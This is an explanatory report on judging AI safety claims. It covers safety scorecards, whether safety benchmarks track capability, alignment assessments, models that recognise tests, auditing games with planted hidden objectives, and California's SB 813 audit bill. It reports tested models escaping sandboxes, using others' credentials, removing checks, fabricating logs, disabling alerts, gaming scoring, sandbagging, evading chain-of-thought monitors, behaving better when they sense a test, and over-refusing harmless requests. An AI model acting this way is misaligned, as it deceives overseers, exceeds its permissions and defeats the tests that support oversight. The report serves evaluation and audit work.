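Agreement between safety indices is harder to interpret when they share evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that SaferAI's ratings resembled its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for one of its six domains, so the two sets of ratings are not independent.

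The transparency index is a better comparison. Eight companies appear in both its 2025 edition and the 2026 AI Safety Index, and their rankings correlate at about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. DeepSeek's ranks differ most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. Eight companies is a very small sample, and because both indices reward publication, the correlation may show only that the same companies publish a lot. No one seems to have tested whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer accidents.

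### Warning signs

Some signs of safety-washing are easy to check without a full scorecard. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold changes after a result | Compare dated policies with the dates of the tests | The old wording was vague or tracked the danger badly |
| A figure lacks a denominator | Look for the number of attempts, users or conversations | The totals would reveal commercial secrets |
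| Only the maker has tested a safeguard | Look for named outside testers, their funding and their right to publish | The details would help attackers |
| A report is late or absent | Compare its date with the model's release | The release was a limited trial, or staff were overworked |
| A test disappears from later reports | Compare the tests in successive system cards | Models had begun to get nearly everything right |

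When a developer changes a threshold, it can remove most of the suspicion by reporting the result against both the old and new wording. Refusing to do so would be stronger evidence of safety-washing than the change itself.

Even when a developer reports a failure rate, outsiders need the total number of completions to work out how many failures occurred. Anthropic's rate of fewer than 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls would mean fewer than ten cases in 100,000 completions, but it could mean almost 10,000 in 100 million. The staff who have to catch the failures would have far more work in the second case.

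A late report can be hard to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental. That might excuse the delay if few people could use the model, but it is less convincing for a product open to the public.

Companies may fail to disclose information for many reasons. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for transparency reports and received seven, half as many as the year before. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. Being too busy is a believable reason once, but it becomes less believable if the same company keeps announcing new models.

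### What public evidence cannot reach

Scorecards measure disclosure much better than they measure safety. The transparency index awards some points to a company that says it lacks the information but names the supplier who has it. That is sensible in an index of openness, but these points don't measure how the company behaves. The AI Safety Index includes results from safety benchmarks, though some of these may partly reflect a model's general ability.

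Once SaferAI publishes its criteria, a company can also improve its rating by adding a paragraph for each one, without changing what its engineers do. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores on their index depend considerably on the effort companies put in. They also suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The extra documents may still be useful, since outsiders can later hold the company to any specific promises in them.

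When a scorecard records that a company has published nothing on a subject, the scorers may have overlooked it, because the public record is hard to search completely. For the six companies that did not write their own transparency reports, the researchers searched both by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the people had found on eight.

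Outsiders cannot find in public evidence what a company has not disclosed. Anthropic had the best overall grade in the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The company did not disclose the gap in its biological-weapons filters until August. The graders could not have known about the gap, although anyone with access to the affected platforms' settings could have checked for it.

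## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores as evidence of safety, but a model can do better on a safety benchmark just because it knows more and reasons better. A developer could therefore publish a better safety score by training a bigger model, without doing any new work on safety.

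Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, devised a way to check whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability. They focus on one kind of safety-washing, in which people present capability gains as safety gains. They want developers to aim instead for differential safety progress, which means improving a model's safety more than its other qualities.

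### How the method works

The researchers collected scores for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. The scores came from 12 benchmarks of general capability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. All the models were open, and the most capable chat models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B.

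They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. Benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together get the most weight. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, whose squares add up to 1, then:

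capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3% of the variation in the base models'.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if there is no consistent relationship. They also compared the safety rankings with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

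The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
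| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with deliberately altered text | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. TruthfulQA correlated with the capability score about as strongly as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the researchers used to calculate that score.

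### What high and negative correlations mean

When a benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a better score may show only that the model is more capable. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, is a good illustration because the mathematics shows why. One common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better models. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

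Brier score = average squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's actual chance of being right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second model's better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.25, where lower is better) comes entirely from its higher accuracy. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

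A strongly negative correlation means models tend to get worse on the safety measure as they become more capable. For example, WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build weapons, and more capable models know more of the answers, which lowers their safety scores. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary progress to solve the problem. But a small model can get an excellent safety score on WMDP because it doesn't know the answers, so a good score is not necessarily evidence of a good safeguard.

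### An example with five models

Suppose five models have the following scores. The figures are invented, and higher safety scores are better.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Lack of dangerous knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −2 | 41 | 55 | 75 |
| B | −1 | 48 | 78 | 66 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| D | 1 | 57 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 72 | 70 | 44 |

With n models and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D are swapped, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, S is 20 and the correlation is 0. For lack of dangerous knowledge, S is 38 and the correlation is −0.9.

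Now suppose the same company made D and E and announces that E is safer because its truthfulness score is 15 points higher. E is also more capable, and that alone could explain the gain. If the company had instead retrained D with a new honesty technique, and its truthfulness score had risen from 57 to 72 while its capability score stayed at 1, the same 15-point gain would be much better evidence that the technique worked.

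### What the researchers recommend

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design benchmarks that separate safety from capability. They also ask developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and to recheck the correlations as training techniques change.

A simpler remedy might be to publish instructions for using each benchmark properly, but the researchers think people will ignore them. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions can't be answered from the information given, and test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. BBQ's creators also included questions that do contain the answer, as a comparison. Scores on these comparison questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet the researchers found Google DeepMind reporting them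 as a safety result.

### Objections

The most basic objection is that a property can improve with capability and still be a safety property. Someone who asks a model about drug doses is safer if it answers correctly, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) accept that some safety properties improve with scale. They would even like training techniques that make as many of these properties as possible improve with capability. They argue that problems which shrink as models improve need less attention from safety researchers.

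For an auditor, the answer depends on the claim. If a developer says its new model repeats fewer misconceptions than the old one, a TruthfulQA score can support this within the limits of that test. If the developer attributes the improvement to its safety work, it needs a comparison with models of similar capability.

Even then, a high correlation may partly reflect successful safety work. A commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have had better safety techniques. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models that had received a lot of safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and depend on the models chosen, and suggested comparing only models trained in similar ways.

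Correlations can vary greatly with the choice of models. In the 2024 results, the correlation for BBQ's unanswerable questions was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. The test's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with all 20. Small samples also produce strong correlations by chance. If five models were ranked at random, the correlation would be 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time, so a researcher checking 50 unrelated benchmarks on five models could expect about two such results.

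A low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety, since a benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation reveals little about a benchmark's quality, so their method can give a reason to doubt a safety score but cannot confirm that the benchmark measures safety.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

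Social scientists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. One way to check this is to compare how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same thing should rank them in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that could not rank models reliably. The instructions for one of these required a single-word answer, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

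Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks in the same category were frequently close to zero or negative. This may be because a word like "bias" covers many things, rather than because of flaws in the benchmarks. A developer therefore can't use one bias score to support a general claim that its model is unbiased.

The study also supports the main finding from 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks in their own category, although the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ's accuracy score, which covers both kinds of question, behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage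 doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

The grading method also affects benchmark scores. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade written answers tended to agree with each other more than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing.

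A model can also do well on refusal benchmarks by refusing too much. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests generally scored lower on answering harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. The eight benchmarks seemed to measure three separate abilities, and a single overall factor explained only 47% of the variation. A developer that averages such benchmarks into one safety score can therefore hide a serious weakness in one area behind a strength in another.

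### Newer models and agents

The models in the 2024 study are now old. Desai and colleagues tested 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. However, all their tests involved a single question and answer, so they reveal little about agents, which use tools and take many steps to complete a task.

Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3-mini, an early reasoning model. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60). But capability was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (0.08), and more capable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the last comparison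 from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the sample was too small to tell whether the change was real.

The study also found faults that a correlation with capability would not reveal. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2u / (1 + u), where u is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge u is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, a model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. An agent can therefore look safe only because it is incompetent, in which case a more competent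 successor may not look safe.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers could have similar capability scores but quite different safety scores. Their study cannot show why, but developers' choices about safety could explain the differences.

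No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2024 method on the frontier models of autumn 2026. The newer studies make it likely that some safety benchmarks still mostly track capability, but they do not establish which ones do for the latest reasoning models and agents. A rerun would have to account for models that behave better when they recognise a test. Until someone publishes one, a developer that cites a higher benchmark score as safety progress should report how much of the gain remains among models of similar capability.

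## How much can tests show about whether a model is aligned?

A developer that claims its model is aligned relies on an alignment assessment, which combines benchmarks with other kinds of test and observation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour. Anthropic also inspects the model's internals.

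### What an alignment assessment contains

Behavioural tests put a model in a prepared situation and record what it does. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

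Fixed tests make it easy to compare models and to notice when a new one is worse than the last. But they catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and many stop too early. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user has rephrased it several times. Kumari reports that Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests on these grounds in a November 2026 paper.

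Automated searches test models in more situations. An AI auditing agent invents a situation, talks to the model for many turns and follows up on anything that looks suspicious. Another AI model usually grades the conversation. OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating logs without telling the user.

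A discovery like this proves that a model can behave badly, but it doesn't show how often the model will do so in ordinary use, because the auditor was looking for unusual situations. The results also depend on the auditor's starting instructions and on the grader. If models from one family invent the situations, act in them and grade the behavior, they may all overlook the same things.

Records of training and internal use show how a model behaves when it has real work to do. OpenAI found that one agent had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it thought this included monitoring notifications. Few testers would have thought to check for that. But the records cover only what has already happened, and there are far too many for people to read, so companies need automated monitors. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded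 and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. The recorded incidents include only those the company noticed, so these tests may overstate how much a monitor catches.

Researchers can inspect a model's internals for patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it works, that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". These patterns can help explain why a model did something. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic found signs in its internals that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions could have taken them for mistakes. But researchers can misread a pattern, and finding no sign of deception does not prove that a model is honest. Outsiders also can't inspect a closed model's internals unless the developer lets them.

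### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of cases and that a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, the tester solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is approximately −ln(0.05), and the approximation holds when this bound is small.

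| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound. But to rule out a rate of one in ten million by testing alone, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure, which is hardly practical if someone has to design and grade a long task for each one.

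The bound gets weaker if the grader misses some failures. If the grader catches only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, so 3,000 trials with no detected failures are still consistent with nearly 17,000 failures in ten million uses.

The upper bound on a behaviour's rate also gets weaker if the trials resemble one another. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, with scores averaged over about 1,250 simulated conversations from 250 starting prompts. If some behaviour had never appeared in 1,250 independent conversations, its rate in similar conversations would be below about 0.24%. But if conversations with the same starting prompt always turned out alike, there would really be only 250 trials, and the bound would be 1.2%.

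### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests. That may be false if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

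These scores show how well models can recognise a test when someone asks them directly, assuming they answer honestly. They don't show how often models wonder unprompted whether they are being tested. Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic therefore also looks in the model's internals for awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong author cheema (2026) examines the results for Mythos 5.2. The model scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's scale, a score that high means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema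 finds the system card's wording confusing and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar cases from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of the real cases.

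Success seemed to depend most on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. This is plausible, since a model that expects a trick may distrust a genuine warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match tests to real cases and that six models is a small sample.

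An informal experiment on Fable 5.2 found the opposite effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the model in an environment where it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

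The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so if the effect is real, Mythos 5.2's low rate of sandbox escapes may be partly because it recognises traps. We cannot tell from the rate alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

One way to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to suppress the internal patterns associated with that awareness and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing these patterns altered safety-relevant behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer.

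If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time, so the n in the 3/n bound should count only those. If it recognises 80% of 3,000 tests, 600 remain and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises 99%, 30 remain and the bound is about 10%, and if it recognises all of them, a clean record sets no upper bound.

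Testers can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at recognizing tests. More capable models notice when tool results contradict each other or when an obstacle looks planted, so an environment that convinced one model may not convince its successor. Models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

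### Why assessments may deserve less confidence

Developers often support claims about a new model by comparing it with an older one. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Critics of alignment assessments question several steps in such arguments.

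Good behaviour in tests is evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a misaligned model would have behaved worse. After reading the system card for Claude 4, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same observations. The blogger strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

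To get through an assessment this way, a deceptive model would need to recognise at least the tests that could expose it. The measurements suggest that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests. They do not show that any model uses this ability to hide a harmful aim, but they make that harder to rule out.

A comparison with an older model also carries over any mistake in the older model's assessment. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk within weeks of the Opus 5 card. Opus 5 might still have been as safe as Fable 5, but that comparison was now less reassuring.

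The same alignment test score may mean less for a newer model than for an older one. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a sign of falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to get harder.

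Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. But it also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research (the study of model internals), and it assesses the risk as low. If each of these four had an independent 50% chance of missing a misaligned model, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 6%.

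This is a reasonable reply, though the four checks are not fully independent. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being watched might pass all of the first three. Internal use is probably the hardest of those three to fake, because the work is real and the model has less reason to suspect a test.

More disclosure solves only part of the problem. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received unredacted samples of data from the Claude 4 alignment assessments. Such samples let a reviewer check whether a company has described the model's behaviour fairly, but not whether the model would behave the same way in other situations.

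### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

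This is encouraging evidence that auditors with good access can find a concealed objective. But because only one team lost, the effect of access can't be separated from differences in skill or luck. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four models for each behaviour.

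The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. After each attempt it could make ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool used another AI model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

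Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some targets but did not match the best tools that worked from outside. One of them altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. So more access is not enough if the auditor cannot use it well.

The auditor's success also depended on the training method. Averaged across the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model that developed a harmful objective by accident.

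A planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one. Narrow extra training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model, whereas an objective that emerged over the whole of training could be more diffuse. The auditors in these games also know that there is something to find, while a real auditor does not and has to decide when to stop looking. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget for each attempt, so a stronger auditor with more time might have done better.

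Auditors have more trouble when a model deliberately underperforms. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in another 2025 game, black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify models that did this. This matters for safety claims that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous.

### Testing another company's models

A company's own tests tend to miss the same problems its staff overlook. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the other's tests, and they exchanged results before publishing.

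Bowman and colleagues found no egregious misalignment in any of the models, but all of them showed some concerning behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often did as well as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, or better, but it refused harmless requests more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its own tests on Anthropic's models the same day.

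In the exercise, each company's models took tests that their developer had not designed. But Anthropic could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and it had more access to and experience with its own models. One Claude model ran the automated conversations and another graded them. The grader usually had no indication of which company's model it was grading, which guards against favouritism, but it could still give higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Anthropic therefore drew broad conclusions and did not treat the exact scores as meaningful.

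A third party can avoid some of these problems by running the same tests on every company's models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often models game a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports results from December 2026 for 25 scenarios. The rate of gaming was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

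The scenarios Gray Swan happened to choose are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 4.1% to 62.8%, but they could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, since a single scenario makes up 4% of the set. The models with the lowest rates are also ones whose developers report increased evaluation awareness. To tell how much of their lead would remain in real use, Gray Swan would need to measure how often each model recognised the test.

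## Who takes part in a multi-stakeholder audit scheme, and what does the law require?

In a multi-stakeholder audit scheme, several kinds of party set the standards, do the checking or oversee the checkers, so that neither the developer nor the state does all of it alone. The scheme includes parties with powers that an outside tester such as Gray Swan lacks. An outside tester can compare models already on sale, but it cannot order a developer to hand over its training records, and nobody has to act on its findings.

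### What each party can contribute

| Party | What it can contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the records and staff who understand them | Has an interest in a good result |
| Auditor | An outside judgement of the evidence | Sees only what a law or contract entitles it to see |
| Standard-setter | One definition of a pass for every company | Does not find out who passes |
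| Accreditor of auditors | Checks on auditors' competence and independence, and the power to remove bad ones | Cannot repeat every audit |
| Government | The power to require an audit, read secret material or stop a release | Usually changes its rules more slowly than developers change their models |
| Insurer | A price for the risk, and conditions of cover | Has few past AI disasters from which to calculate a price |
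| Customer | The option of refusing to buy an unaudited model | Rarely has the skill or access to test one |
| Employee | Knowledge of what happened inside the company | May lose a job by speaking up |
| Affected public | Reports of harms that testers missed | Cannot see confidential evidence |

Members of the public sometimes find problems that experts overlook. In 2020, Twitter introduced a tool that cropped photographs automatically, and users soon noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter later confirmed the problem, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

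The analysis also describes an audit of American Airlines' booking system in the 1980s. The airline had let other carriers use the system, and the audit found that it listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president did not deny this and told Congress that the extra business was the reason for building the system. Addressing the bias took regulation as well as the audit.

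Insurers that pay for accidents have a good reason to find out whether safeguards work. But they normally cap what they will pay, so they have much less reason to care how far the losses from a catastrophe would exceed the cap.

### Governing the rules and doing the checking

"Multi-stakeholder" can describe two different arrangements. In one, many parties agree on the rules and a single auditor applies them. In the other, several parties check the same developer, each by its own methods. Anthropic's pilot risk report was checked in the second way, with METR and a team of Anthropic's own staff each writing a review.

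Shared rules make it easier for a customer to compare two companies, but they do not help much if the only auditor is careless. Separate checks by several auditors can catch one auditor's mistakes, but the verdicts may not be comparable if the auditors asked different questions. A scheme can use both shared rules and separate checks, though this costs more.

A scheme's name doesn't reliably show how it works. For example, the first version of SB 813, a California bill on AI audits, would have created "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each would have been a private body that wrote its own plan, certified AI models under that plan and audited its own independence from the industry.

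### The case for involving several parties

One argument for involving several parties is that none of them can skew the result alone. A later version of SB 813, for example, would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. Two members would have come from AI businesses, leaving them two votes short of a majority. The other five would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General.

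But the Governor would have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that one branch of government would have too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let each house of the legislature fill one seat. Another amendment replaced the head of the accountancy board with an accountant chosen by the Governor, who would therefore still have appointed four of the seven. In judging such a body, it matters who chooses its members as well as which groups they come from.

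The other argument is that the parties pool their knowledge. An engineer knows which logs to ask for, a biologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and an accountant knows how to trace a record back to its source. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and the other fields that use AI. It preferred established standards organisations, in which thousands of experts work on specialised committees for many years. That would bring in more expertise, but developers release new models every few months, so many would come out while the committees were still working.

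### The case against

Critics of multi-stakeholder schemes worry most about capture, in which the industry comes to control the body meant to check it. Companies can afford to send well-prepared staff to every meeting, but few charities can. But excluding companies has drawbacks too. TechNet, a trade association, warned in 2025 that standards written without them might focus on public disclosures and neglect internal work such as testing. A scheme can limit the risk of capture by letting companies advise but not decide. Competing companies may also expose each other's self-serving proposals, though this won't help when they all want the same thing, such as a cheaper audit.

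A group that needs everyone's agreement may also settle for rules weak enough for its least willing member to accept. Those rules can still be a start, as long as somebody has the power to tighten them later.

If five organisations approve a bad audit, each can blame the other four. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making one party answerable. Illinois, for example, requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results. In the worst case, a scheme spreads responsibility so widely that an injured person has nobody to sue. Critics said the first version of SB 813 would have had this effect.

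### How California rewrote SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one private organisation to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing these models and applications and for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could not modify the plans.

Developers had a strong incentive to seek certification, because a certificate was a complete defence against claims that the certified model had injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up and that independent experts could update their standards faster.

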